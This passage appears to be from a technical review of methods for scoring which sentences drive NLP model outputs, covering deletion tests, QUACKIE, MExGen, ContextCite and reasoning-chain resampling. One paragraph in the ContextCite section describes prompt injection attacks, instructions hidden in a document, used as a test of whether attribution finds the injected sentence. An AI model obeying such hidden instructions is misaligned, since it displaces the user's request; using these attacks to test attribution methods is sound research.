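| Sentences, scored directly | 61% | 55% | 57% |
| Sentences, from summed token scores | 68% | 62% | 69% |

For every model and dataset, less text had to be deleted when removing tokens than when removing sentences. In a film review of average length, 61 per cent is about six of the ten sentences. The smaller deletions for tokens surprised Zafar and colleagues, because people in their study labelled texts more accurately with sentence highlights than with token highlights.

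They suggest redundancy as one possible reason. In one negative review, the important tokens are spread over the whole text, so changing the label might require removing nearly every sentence that contains one. This fits T-EBAnO's results, in which removing one or two sentences from a film review seldom had a large effect.

But the measure also penalises sentences for words that make no difference to the classifier. Deleting the two complaints from the short film review changes its label and removes 9 of its 13 words, or 69 per cent. Suppose that the classifier reacts only to "no sense" and "wooden" in those complaints. Deleting just these three words would also change the label, but would remove only 23 per cent of the review. Both explanations contain the same evidence, and the 46-point difference comes entirely from "The plot makes" and "The acting is".

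The token figures may also look better than they should, because the damage from deleting scattered tokens can itself change the label.

The results show that a user who wants the smallest deletion that changes the label should look for words, but they don't show that the sentence scores misrepresent the classifier. A baseline that deletes sentences in random order would help separate the effect of the scores from the effect of deleting whole sentences. The scores would be useless if random deletion also changed the label after about 61 per cent of a review, but informative if it took 90 per cent.

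Comparing methods that use the same unit avoids the problem of idle words. For BERT on film reviews, removing sentences in order of their direct SHAP scores required deleting 61 per cent of the text, compared with 68 per cent for summed SHAP scores and 78 per cent for summed Integrated Gradients scores. The direct scores therefore ranked the sentences best for this purpose.

### QUACKIE: a benchmark with a known answer

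All the measures so far evaluate an explanation by querying the classifier again. A benchmark can instead use a task in which the important part of the text is known in advance. Jacovi and Goldberg object to having people mark that part by hand, because such labels reflect what a model *should* use, and so reward plausibility.

*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) turns question answering into classification so that nobody has to mark explanations by hand. A classifier receives a question and a passage, and decides whether the passage contains the answer. The explanation method must then find the sentence that matters most for a "yes". The correct choice is the sentence with the answer, which the question-answering dataset already identifies.

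One passage describes a Norman attack on the city of Dyrrachium. For the question "When did the Normans attack Dyrrachium?", the correct sentence is the one that contains "1185". For "Where was Dyrrachium located?", the correct sentence is the next one, which mentions the Adriatic. Both questions use the same passage, so a method can't succeed by always choosing the sentence that sounds most important.

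Rychener and colleagues use the whole sentence containing the answer because the answer alone may not show that the question is answerable. If the question asks for the capital of France, a model without outside knowledge needs "The capital of France is" as well as "Paris". They count only passages that the classifier labels correctly and that contain an answer, because a passage without an answer has no correct sentence to find.

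Methods that score words must combine their scores into sentence scores, by adding them up or taking the highest. The benchmark then applies three metrics, each averaged over all passages and, in the tables, multiplied by 100 for the first two:

- **IoU** (intersection over union) measures the overlap between the sentences in the explanation and the correct sentence. When a method selects one sentence, IoU is simply the percentage of passages for which it chooses the right one.
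- **HPD** (highest precision for detection) is 1 divided by the rank of the correct sentence, so second place earns 0.5 and fourth place 0.25.
- **SNR** (signal-to-noise ratio) measures how far the correct sentence's score is from the others:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\bigl(s_{\text{correct}} - \operatorname{mean}(s_{\text{others}})\bigr)^2}{\operatorname{std}(s_{\text{others}})^2}.$$

The table shows results on 5,597 passages from SQuAD 2.0 for "Classif", a RoBERTa classifier trained to recognise answerable questions. LIME and SHAP removed words, and each sentence's score is the sum of its word scores. Saliency uses gradients, so someone with only black-box access to the model can't use it.

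| Method | Altered texts per passage | IoU | HPD | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 24.64 | 40.28 | 37.70 |
| SHAP | 10 | 30.48 | 41.22 | 73.24 |
| LIME | 10 | 37.70 | 50.29 | 39.23 |
| SHAP | 100 | 54.85 | 63.93 | 42.27 |
| LIME | 100 | 58.04 | 66.50 | 39.30 |
| Saliency | – | 74.74 | 79.91 | 37.29 |
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.55 | 90.75 | 39.48 |
| GUTEK | 100 | 91.38 | 93.02 | 35.49 |

With ten altered texts, GUTEK found the correct sentence in 88.55 per cent of passages. LIME found it in 37.70 per cent with ten altered texts and in 58.04 per cent with 100. Rychener and colleagues attribute GUTEK's advantage to its altered texts being more natural and to there being far fewer possible texts.

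The SNR values are weak evidence of fidelity. Random scores get an SNR of 37.70, and GUTEK's SNR with 100 texts is lower, even though GUTEK finds the correct sentence more often than random scoring does. Because the formula squares the difference, a correct sentence that scores far below the others counts as much as one that scores far above them. Rychener and colleagues treat SNR as a secondary metric and warn that a method could raise it artificially by making the scores of unimportant sentences more alike.

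### How fair is the comparison with LIME?

The IoU gap is large, but the benchmark suits GUTEK. The correct answer is always one sentence, the unit GUTEK scores. LIME has to estimate a weight for each of about 138 words, and the benchmark then adds these weights up, a use LIME wasn't built for. The benchmark also doesn't measure how well a method finds the right words within a sentence, which LIME can do and GUTEK can't.

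The limit of ten altered texts also favors GUTEK over LIME. Ten are enough for GUTEK to try removing each sentence of a five-sentence passage in turn, but LIME uses 5,000 by default, which Rychener and colleagues estimated would take close to 200 days of computing on their hardware. When they ran LIME with 1,000 altered texts on a random subset of passages, it still did worse than GUTEK, so the limit doesn't explain the whole gap.

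Ten texts offer less of an advantage when passages are longer. On Reddit posts, which average nearly nine sentences, GUTEK's IoU with Classif was 71.62 with ten texts and 80.62 with 100. GUTEK still scored well above LIME, which reached 50.33 with 100 texts.

GUTEK differs from LIME both in removing whole sentences and in how it chooses texts. No other black-box method in the comparison removed whole sentences, so the results can't separate the effects of these two differences. Running LIME with sentences as units would separate them. Leave-one-out would be another useful baseline because a single sentence is decisive in this task.

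Rychener and colleagues tested their assumption that the classifier relies on the sentence with the answer. Keeping only that sentence lowered Classif's probability for "answerable" by an average of 0.03 on SQuAD, while removing it lowered the probability by 0.62. They conclude that the sentence is necessary and sufficient.

Rychener and colleagues also report that removing text changes this model's probability by either 0 or 1. The second figure, an average fall of 0.62, therefore means that the model still classified about 38 per cent of passages as answerable after the answer was removed. It may have relied on the topic of the passage, for example. The answer sentence is sufficient in nearly all passages but necessary in only about 62 per cent.

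GUTEK still ranked the answer sentence first in 88.55 per cent of passages. So in at least a quarter of all passages, it chose a sentence whose removal didn't change the label. It could have found that sentence through very small changes in probability or by removing it together with another sentence. The benchmark counts these choices as correct, but the sentence would count as unimportant in a leave-one-out test that requires the label to change.

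The results also depend on the classifier. Rychener and colleagues tested a second model, "QA", which looks for the answer itself. With this model on SQuAD, simple gradients reached an IoU of 91.12 and GUTEK 90.53, so a user with full access to the model would have gained nothing from removing sentences. GUTEK was the best method in the comparison for a user with black-box access.

QUACKIE therefore gives good evidence that removing sentences finds a single decisive sentence with few queries. It doesn't test cases with redundant evidence, such as the film review, because its tasks are designed on the assumption that one sentence contains the answer. It also excludes the classifier's mistakes, although a user may need an explanation most when the model is wrong.

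### Comparing models with different weights

Randomisation tests change the model but keep the text the same. Zafar and colleagues used three versions of each classifier. Two had the same training but started from different random weights. In the third, which they call untrained, they randomised every layer outside the encoder, the large network that turns text into embeddings.

They then ran two tests, comparing the 25 per cent of units with the highest scores in each model:

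- **Different initialisations test.** The two trained models make almost the same predictions, so their explanations should overlap a great deal.
- **Untrained model test.** The untrained model hasn't learned the task, so its explanations should overlap little with those of the trained model.

A method that always highlighted the first sentence would score perfectly on the first test and fail the second, so both are necessary.

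The first test also relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This assumption can be false. One film-review classifier might rely on ratings such as "4/10" and another on adjectives, and they could still agree on nearly every review. Faithful explanations of these two models would differ, and the test would count the difference as a fault.

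On film reviews with BERT and direct SHAP scores, the two trained models had identical lists of top sentences for 53 per cent of reviews, but never identical lists of top tokens. Chance can't explain the result for sentences, because two random lists of two sentences out of ten are identical only 2 per cent of the time, and lists of three less than 1 per cent. The result for tokens is less informative, because lists of dozens of tokens are much less likely to be identical than lists of two or three sentences.

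The table shows the median overlap for sentences minus the median overlap for tokens, in percentage points, as a range over four models. Sentences do better in the first test if the difference is positive, and in the second if it is negative.

| Test | Film reviews | Medical abstracts | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different initialisations | +5 to +22 | +9 to +17 | −25 to −4 |
| Untrained model | −17 to +14 | −17 to +2 | −44 to −6 |

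Sentences did better than tokens in eight of twelve settings in the first test and ten of twelve in the second. But on Wikipedia articles, which have 117 sentences on average, tokens did better in the first test for all four models. Two models that agreed on at least 96 per cent of articles agreed less about the important sentences than about the important tokens.

Redundancy may explain the reversal. An article with dozens of promotional sentences offers many ways to reach the same label, and two models may give most weight to different sentences. Sampling error probably isn't the main reason, because repeated runs on the same model gave more stable results for sentences than for tokens on these articles too. The reversal also counts against the idea that larger units always make explanations more robust. Most of the reversal disappeared when Zafar and colleagues added up token scores instead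 of removing sentences, with differences between −12 and +5 points.

### The untrained model test and chance

In the untrained model test, the trained and untrained BERT models had no top sentences in common for 49 per cent of film reviews, compared with 8 per cent for tokens. Zafar and colleagues emphasise this difference as evidence in favour of sentences, but short lists often have nothing in common by chance.

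A quarter of ten sentences is 2.5, so the list for an average review contains two or three, depending on rounding. The chance that two random lists share nothing is

$$\frac{\binom{8}{2}}{\binom{10}{2}} = \frac{28}{45} \approx 62\%$$

for lists of two, and

$$\frac{\binom{7}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{35}{120} \approx 29\%$$

for lists of three. The reported 49 per cent lies between these values, so a method that assigned random scores to the sentences could have produced much the same figure. (Reviews vary in length, so an exact baseline would need the number of sentences in each one.) Random lists of tokens behave differently. A review has about 232 words, and two random selections of a quarter of them would almost always share some.

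This also affects the median differences in the table. Two random lists containing a quarter of the words overlap by about 14 per cent, while two random lists of two sentences out of ten usually don't overlap. Chance alone can therefore give sentences an apparent advantage of more than ten points, close to the three negative results for film reviews (−17, −16 and −11). Wikipedia articles provide better evidence because a quarter of their 117 sentences is about 29, and random lists of that length also overlap by about 14 per cent, so list length doesn't explain the differences there.

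Another difficulty is that the untrained BERT model predicted the same label as the trained one for only 26 per cent of film reviews. Each explanation concerns the label that its own model predicted, so most pairs of explanations concern opposite labels. The untrained model's accuracy was 27 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two equally common labels, so it seems to have distinguished positive from negative reviews but reversed the labels. If so, faithful explanations might highlight the same sentences for both models, and the test would penalise them for it.

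The advantage also depends on the scoring method. With Integrated Gradients, sentences still did better in most settings of the first test, but tokens did better in ten of twelve settings of the second. The untrained model test therefore doesn't show that sentence-level explanations are better in general.

### Recent criticism of deletion tests

Results on word-level explanations confirm that which method scores best can depend on the measure. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP, a new SHAP variant and leave-one-out. On a medical triage task, LIME had the best comprehensiveness (0.455), while the new variant had the best sufficiency (−0.124, against −0.096 for LIME).

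Leave-one-out consistently did worse than the three methods that remove words in combination, as would be expected if some words were redundant. On a task of classifying how two sentences relate, leave-one-out had a comprehensiveness of 4.138 in log-odds, compared with 4.709 to 4.927 for the others.

A deletion with no effect is also easy to misread. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features inside a language model instead of sentences. When the researchers inserted a sentiment signal into the text, SHAP identified the features that responded to it with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the signal, the AUROC was only 0.520 and 0.509 in two tests, yet a separate readout of the model registered the deletion correctly in 77 per cent of pairs. The researchers suggest that the deletion changed many features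 slightly, so no single change was large enough to detect, and they warn that a null result does not prove that no feature carries the effect. The same caution applies to the plot complaint's comprehensiveness of 0.

The paper also found that most apparent links between SHAP scores and causal effects disappeared after a correction for the number of tests. A sample of 20 features was too small to support a claim about fidelity, because the result depended on which features were in the sample. Researchers comparing sentence-level methods run a similar risk when they try many measures, models and datasets and report only the best result.

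Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures disagree because a list of important sentences is ambiguous, so a better measure would not remove the disagreement. The list could mean that the label depends on these sentences, which comprehensiveness tests; that they are enough to produce the label, which sufficiency tests; or that removing them will lower the output by a certain amount, which infidelity tests. Each measure can therefore be correct about the claim it tests, and the right one depends on how people will use the explanation.

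This argument could let developers choose whichever measure favours their product, so Shanklin and colleagues want them to justify the choice based on the setting. Their example is the notice that a lender in the United States must send after refusing credit, which has to state the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules forbids leaving any of them out. If two reasons were each enough for a refusal, a notice that gave only one would do well on sufficiency. Measuring comprehensiveness would reveal the omission, as it does when an explanation of the film review gives one complaint instead of both.

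Even a good measure is usually averaged over many texts, and the average can hide poor explanations of individual texts. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be faithful everywhere, because every explanation simplifies the model. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular tasks, models and even single inputs. A program can do this for one review by removing additional random sets of sentences, running the classifier on the remaining text, and comparing its outputs with the surrogate's predictions.

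## Explaining generated text

A classifier outputs the probability of a label, but a language model that summarises an article outputs text. Removing a sentence from the article can change the summary's wording, its content or both. A program must express that change as a number before it can apply any scoring rule. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a function that does this a scalarizer. Its output replaces $v(S)$, and leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values then work as they do for a classifier.

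### Turning an answer into a number

Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sentences about Beyoncé. The first describes her as a singer, and the second says she was born and raised in Houston. Asked for her birthplace, the model answers "She was born and raised in Houston". Removing the second sentence makes it answer that the context doesn't contain this information, while removing only the words "and raised" makes it answer "She was born in Houston". Any reasonable measure should show a large change for the first removal. For the second, only the wording changes and the birthplace stays the same, so the right result depends on whether the user wants to explain the fact or the exact sentence.

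Under grey-box access, a program doesn't have to compare texts. It gives the model the altered input followed by the original answer, and reads off how likely the model was to write that answer:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p\,(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_S)$$

Here $x_S$ is the input with only the units in $S$, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the original answer, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\ell$ is the answer's length. Dividing by $\ell$ prevents long answers from getting lower values just for their length. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 given the full input but 0.4 and 0.1 without a certain sentence. The average log-probability falls from −0.16 to −1.61, so leave-one-out gives the sentence a score of +1.45.

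The model generates no new text in this procedure, so one run per altered input is enough. But the measure depends on the original answer's exact wording. Removing "and raised" could sharply lower that answer's probability even though the model would still name Houston. The program also needs the probabilities of tokens that the altered input makes very unlikely, which an API may not supply if it returns only the few most likely tokens.

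Under text-only access, the model writes a new answer to each altered input, and the program compares it with the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested five measures for this:

- **Embedding similarity** is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two answers.
- **BERTScore** matches the tokens of one answer with similar tokens of the other and measures how well they match.
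- **BARTScore** is the probability that a second language model would produce the original answer after reading the new one.
- **SUMM** works almost like BARTScore, with a summarisation model as the second model. It imitates the way the SHAP software library handles text-only access.
- **Entailment** uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "She was born and raised in Houston" implies "She was born in Houston", but the reverse isn't true, so a test in one direction could miss the lost detail. The experiments combined both directions.

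None of these measures detects a change in probability that leaves the answer the same. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "Houston" from 0.99 to 0.60, "Houston" is still the most likely answer, so the sentence scores zero.

The choice of measure affects which parts of the input seem important. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained summaries of news articles with each measure and compared the resulting rankings by Spearman correlation. BERTScore and embedding similarity agreed closely (0.91), as did BARTScore and SUMM (0.95), which used the same second model. Log-probability agreed much less with the text-only measures, at 0.43 to 0.58 for the summaries and 0.44 to 0.47 in a question-answering test. The researchers recommend log-probability where it is available, because its explanations also did well when scored with another measure. They name BERTScore as the closest text-only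 substitute, but at a correlation of 0.58 the rankings can still differ in many places.

### Random answers and repeated queries

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same input can produce different answers. This affects text-only measures in two ways.

A program can overstate a sentence's influence if it uses the original answer's similarity with itself, which is 1, as the baseline. A second answer to the same full input might have a similarity of only 0.8 to the original, so altering a sentence with no influence would still appear to lower the similarity by 0.2. The program must therefore also generate fresh answers to the full input and use their average similarity to the original answer as the baseline.

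The second problem is noise. Suppose the similarity varies between answers to the same input with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the program generates one answer with a sentence and one without it, the difference in similarity has a standard deviation of 0.28, which would hide an effect of 0.1. Averaging 32 answers on each side reduces this standard deviation to 0.05, but leave-one-out would then need 352 queries instead of 11 for a ten-sentence text. A method that fits a surrogate can use the extra queries for new combinations of sentences instead of repeats, because each query provides information about all the sentences.

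Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoided this noise with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The explanation then applies to the greedy answer, which may differ from what users normally see. Log-probability avoids both problems because it measures how likely one fixed answer is, without generating new ones.

### MExGen

The method that Monteiro Paes and colleagues built on these measures is called MExGen, and its peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025. It explains summaries and answers that a model bases on a supplied text, in five steps:

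1. It divides the text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words, and sets aside parts that need no score, such as punctuation, the system prompt and the user's question.
2. It starts with large units, usually sentences, and queries the model on copies of the text from which some of them are missing.
3. It turns each result into a number with one of the measures above.
4. It computes a score for every unit.
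5. It splits the highest-scoring units into smaller ones and repeats steps 2 to 4, leaving the remaining units whole.

The final explanation therefore contains scores for both whole sentences and phrases. In a ten-sentence article, eight sentences might have one score each, while the two most important ones have a score for every phrase. This shows which part of an important sentence mattered without the need to test every phrase in the article.

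To choose the units to split, MExGen first rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest 1:

$$\psi_i = 2\,\frac{\phi_i - \min_j \phi_j}{\max_j \phi_j - \min_j \phi_j} - 1$$

MExGen then splits the units whose rescaled scores are among the $k$ highest and reach a threshold. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1 are rescaled to 1, 0.67, −0.33 and −1. With $k = 3$ and a threshold of 1/3, MExGen splits the first two units. The highest unit always gets a rescaled score of 1, so MExGen splits it even if all the original scores were tiny and the model hardly used the text.

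For step 4, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use leave-one-out or one of two methods whose number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of units.

C-LIME is a version of LIME that stays close to the original text. It never removes more than two or three units at once, and it uses about five or ten altered texts per unit instead of LIME's default of several thousand in total. Instead of weighting texts by distance, as LIME does, it groups them by the number of missing units (zero, one, two and so on). Each group receives the same total weight, divided equally among its texts. C-LIME resembles GUTEK in favoring small removals, but GUTEK gives every text it queries the same weight.

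L-SHAP reduces the cost of Shapley values by varying only the neighbours of a unit. If $B_i$ contains the units within a distance of $r$ from unit $i$, and the program removes at most $q$ of them together, the score is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{q+1} \sum_{\substack{A \subseteq B_i \\ |A| \le q}} \binom{|B_i|}{|A|}^{-1} \bigl[\, v(N \setminus A) - v(N \setminus (A \cup \{i\})) \,\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the effect of removing unit $i$ when the neighbours in $A$ are already missing. The formula averages this effect over all sets $A$ of the same size, then averages the results across sizes. With $r = 2$ and $q = 2$, a unit in the middle of a text has four neighbours and 11 possible sets $A$.

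For the three-sentence film review, these settings cover every combination, so L-SHAP gives each complaint its exact Shapley value of 0.217. But if the praise stood between the two complaints and $r$ were 1, L-SHAP would never remove both complaints together, and each would score 0, as it does under leave-one-out. L-SHAP could similarly miss facts that an article states in its opening and repeats near the end.

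Redundancy can also interfere with the refinement. If two sentences contain the same fact and leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, MExGen may not split either of them, and the phrases that state the fact then never get a score. This could have happened in the experiments with the larger models, where Monteiro Paes and colleagues saved queries by using only leave-one-out at the sentence level and applying C-LIME and L-SHAP after splitting the important sentences.

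### MExGen's automated evaluation

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on questions from SQuAD. They used between 500 and 1,000 texts for each pair of model and dataset. The models ranged from DistilBART, a summariser with 306 million parameters, to Flan-UL2, a general language model with 20 billion.

To measure fidelity, they removed units in order from highest to lowest score and recorded how far the output measure fell as the share of missing tokens rose to 20 per cent. The table gives the area under this curve, so a larger area means higher fidelity. They gave PartitionSHAP, a method from the SHAP library that scores spans of tokens, at least as many queries as MExGen.

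| Dataset | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | **13.8** |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.2 | **17.4** |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | **22.4** | 22.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 13.5 | **14.7** |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | **33.2** | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | **26.4** | 26.3 |
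| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | **62.7** | 61.1 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 56.4 | **57.0** |

All three versions of MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight settings. The differences among the three are small, and leave-one-out is never more than 2.5 points behind the best. The adapted forms of LIME and SHAP therefore add little on this measure, and most of the lead over PartitionSHAP probably comes from how MExGen chooses and refines its units. The test counts removed tokens, which favors refinement because removing a phrase deletes fewer words that don't affect the output than removing a whole sentence does.

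In one comparison that isolates the scoring method, Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave C-LIME and a standard version of LIME the same units and the same number of queries on DistilBART's XSUM summaries. C-LIME had clearly higher fidelity, which supports the idea that small removals make better use of a limited number of queries.

The MExGen paper also asked two language models to explain their own summaries. Each model received its summary and the article with numbered units, and listed the units that had mattered most to the summary, in order of importance. MExGen's lists came from C-LIME.

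| Dataset | Model | Measure | MExGen (C-LIME) | Model's own list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | Log-probability | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | BARTScore | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | Log-probability | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | BARTScore | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 |

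Removing text located the influential parts better than asking the model did, but how much better depended on the measure and the model. On CNN/Daily Mail, the list from DeepSeek-V3, the larger of the two models, took a single query and scored 13.5, the same as MExGen with leave-one-out. Newer models might narrow the gap further, so the result doesn't establish a lasting limit on self-explanation.

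### ContextCite

MExGen explains an entire answer, but a user may doubt only one statement in it. *ContextCite* can explain any passage the user selects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the question and the answer up to that passage fixed, and measure how likely the model is to continue with the selected words when parts of the context are missing. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the context into sentences.
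2. Create $n$ altered contexts, leaving out each sentence with a chance of one in two.
3. For each altered context, read off the probability $p$ of the selected passage.
4. Convert $p$ into log-odds, $\log\,(p/(1-p))$.
5. Fit a linear surrogate to the log-odds. Its weights are the sentence scores.

With log-odds, adding up several effects can't produce a probability below 0 or above 1. For long passages, the log-odds are almost the same as the log-probability. A passage of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 0.0012, and both measures are close to −6.7. *ContextCite* doesn't divide by the length, so a longer passage can produce larger scores. In the published examples, the top sentence for one part of a news summary scored 34.3, while the top sentence for a short answer about an Australian politician scored 0.039. This doesn't mean the first sentence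 is hundreds of times as influential, so scores are best compared within one passage.

Step 5 often has fewer queries than sentences, so *ContextCite* uses Lasso, which adds a penalty for large weights to the squared error:

$$\min_{b,\,w} \; \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl( y_i - b - w \cdot z_i \bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |w_j|$$

Here $y_i$ is the log-odds for altered context $i$, $z_i$ is its row of ones and zeros, $b$ is the baseline and $w$ contains the scores. Lasso is reasonable if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption by removing sentences one at a time, counting a sentence as relevant if its removal changed the probability by a factor of at least two. Even long contexts usually had few such sentences, and Lasso then predicted the effects of new removals more accurately than ordinary least squares.

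The experiments in *ContextCite* use 32, 64, 128 or 256 queries. Leave-one-out uses one query per sentence, so the difference between the two methods depends on the length of the context. News articles from CNN/Daily Mail average 32 sentences, so leave-one-out needs about as many queries as the smallest *ContextCite* setting. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset, average 166 sentences and have as many as 872, so 32 queries are far fewer than leave-one-out needs.

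The main tests covered three datasets, with up to 1,000 examples from each, and two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. On held-out removals, summing *ContextCite*'s scores ranked the altered contexts better than summing scores from leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients or sentence similarity, even with only 32 queries. More queries improved the ranking. Attention weights came close to *ContextCite* with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, so a method that works on one model may fail on another. *ContextCite* also did best in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B.

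The comparison with leave-one-out partly favors *ContextCite*, because the test contexts are missing random sets of sentences, like the contexts used to fit its surrogate. Leave-one-out uses only contexts with one sentence missing. *ContextCite*'s scores are less certain to describe small changes to the full context, because its typical query removes about 49 sentences from a 98-sentence context, whereas C-LIME removes no more than three.

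Large removals do help when information is repeated. If three sentences contain the same fact, C-LIME with a limit of two never removes all of them, while *ContextCite* removes all three in four of the 32 altered contexts on average. This advantage disappears if the fact occurs ten times, since only about one altered context in a thousand lacks all ten. Repetition may explain the low scores for the answer about which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented, as the article refers, for example, to "Askin and the Liberals". The model could also have known the answer from its training, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

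Cohen-Wang and colleagues also scored individual words. These scores again matched or beat the other methods, but they predicted held-out removals less well than the sentence scores in the main tests. The researchers suggest that a sparse linear surrogate fits words less well because an answer may depend on many words, and because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. The word test used a different dataset, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

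Another test inserted text with a known effect. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a document so that a model will follow it instead of the user's request. When the attack succeeds, a faithful explanation should rank the sentence with the hidden instruction first. *ContextCite* did so for 90 per cent of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85 per cent of 22 computer-generated ones, and 90 of 91 attacks on Llama-3-8B. One case counted as a failure may have been a correct explanation. Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about a town, and the sentence that *ContextCite* ranked first was about a man who set himself on fire. The model also refused to discuss that subject without the attack.

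Researchers have since approached the same task in other ways. The published version of MExGen criticises *ContextCite* for using a single unit size and requiring probabilities. The methods in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* and *Tokengeist*, both described earlier, change how much computation an explanation takes and what access to the model it needs.

### Resampling the steps of a reasoning model

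Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Each sentence in the chain becomes input for the text that follows, so researchers can ask how much it influences the final answer.

Deleting a step from the finished text is a poor test of whether the answer depended on that step. Suppose a model writes "Each box holds 12 eggs", then "Five boxes hold 60 eggs", and answers 60. If a program deletes only the first sentence, the model will still answer 60, because the second sentence already contains the result. The first sentence would get an importance score of zero even though the second followed from it.

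Earlier researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. This measures what the model would answer from the steps so far, but it can miss the importance of a sentence that leads to the decisive calculation only later. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore cut the text just before a sentence and have the model generate the rest 100 times. They compare how often each final answer occurs with how often it occurs in 100 continuations that keep the sentence.

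Some continuations begin with a sentence that means almost the same as the original, so they don't show what happens in its absence. Bogdan and colleagues drop these, using a threshold for the similarity of the embeddings, and calculate

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\, p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\Vert\, p(A) \,\bigr], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P \Vert Q] = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

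$S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ its replacement. $A$ is the final answer when the model keeps $S_i$, and $A'$ is the final answer when the model instead writes a $T_i$ with a different meaning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the distributions of $A$ and $A'$ differ, and is zero if they are identical.

For example, suppose that the model answers "19" in 80 per cent of the continuations with the sentence and "20" in the rest. With a different sentence, it answers "19" in 30 per cent and "20" in 70 per cent. The importance is then

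$$0.3 \log \frac{0.3}{0.8} + 0.7 \log \frac{0.7}{0.2} \approx 0.58.$$

This number is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence led the model towards the right answer or away from it. Sampling noise can also only push the average upwards. Two sets of 100 continuations drawn from the same two equally likely answers would have an average divergence of about 0.01 by chance. The estimate becomes much less reliable when few replacements differ in meaning, and Bogdan and colleagues warn about cases with fewer than ten.

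They applied the method to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten difficult mathematics questions that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. A question that the model always answered the same way would not have helped, because no sentence could have changed the outcome.

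One question asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits, which would make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal instead, and from there it reaches 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing an immediate answer did not show this rise, because the model had announced the conversion but not yet carried it out.

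The two methods also give different results for which kinds of sentence matter most. When the model had to answer at once, calculations had the largest effect. With resampling, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step, such as one beginning with "Wait". The researchers found the same pattern in a second model with eight billion parameters. Resampling measures where the reasoning could have gone differently, so a calculation may be necessary for the answer and still have low importance, because the model will usually carry it out once the plan is in place.

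Bogdan and colleagues also measured the effect of one sentence on a later one, as the difference in how often the later sentence appears with and without the earlier one. In a problem about page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would go through its steps again. They compared these effects with those from a second method, which stops the model from attending to a sentence. The results were positively correlated in 19 of 20 chains of thought, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the first method, resampling, also captures indirect effects through the sentences in between. The correlations therefore modestly support the scores.

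### When a removed step comes back

When a step is removed from a model's reasoning, the model can write the same idea again a few sentences later. The removed sentence then seems unimportant, even though the model still had its content when it reached its answer. This resembles the two complaints in the film review, except that here the model writes the second copy itself.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by resampling repeatedly. If the content of the removed sentence reappears, they cut the text at that point and let the model continue again. The sentence's resilience is the number of times they must do this before the content stops reappearing. They then calculate importance as before, but use only continuations that contain nothing similar to the sentence, and call the result counterfactual++ importance.

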